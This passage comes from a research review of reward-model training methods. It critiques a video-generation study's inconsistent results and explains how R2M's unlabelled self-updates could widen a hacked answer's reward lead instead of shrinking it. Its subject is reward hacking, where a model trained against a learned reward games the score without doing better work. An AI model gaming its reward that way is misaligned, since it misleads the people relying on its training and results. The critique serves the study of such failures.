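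At step 600, Su and colleagues report motion in 87 per cent of videos and an average quality of 84.1, up from 81.4 before training. But their detailed record of runs includes two versions with the same restraints that average 81.0 and 81.4 at step 600, no better than the original generator. The fixed-reward results also conflict, with image quality at step 500 given as 67.1 in the account of that run and 60.0 in the comparison of methods. And 600 steps is a short test of stability, since the slower of the unrestrained runs collapsed somewhere between steps 400 and 750.

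R2M (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*) updates a language reward model at every training step. The reward model's inputs are each answer and the internal activity of the model that wrote it. R2M updates only the small parts that combine these inputs and produce the score, so it adds little computation.

With Llama-3-8B and the policy-gradient method RLOO, R2M raised the win rate on a length-corrected chat benchmark from 28.4 to 34.5 per cent and made answers 8 per cent shorter. The internal activity contributed to this gain, since replacing it with random noise gave a win rate of 25.4 per cent, and updating only the scoring layer of an ordinary reward model gave 31.0 per cent. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference comparisons also rose, from 72.3 to 78.6 per cent.

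Better answers are only indirect evidence of less hacking, and Huang and colleagues don't measure a hack rate in their main experiments. The updates also use no new labels. For each prompt, R2M treats the answer the reward model scored highest as better and the one it scored lowest as worse, then trains the reward model to separate them further. If the top answer is a hack, the update widens its lead over the lowest-scoring answer when that lead should shrink.

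A second term in the training objective pushes the scores within a group apart. Huang and colleagues argue that random noise cancels out over many groups, so this term should amplify only real differences in quality. But a consistent bias towards hacks doesn't cancel out. The term also rescales each group's scores by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, so it treats a bias of 0.001 much like a bias of 1.
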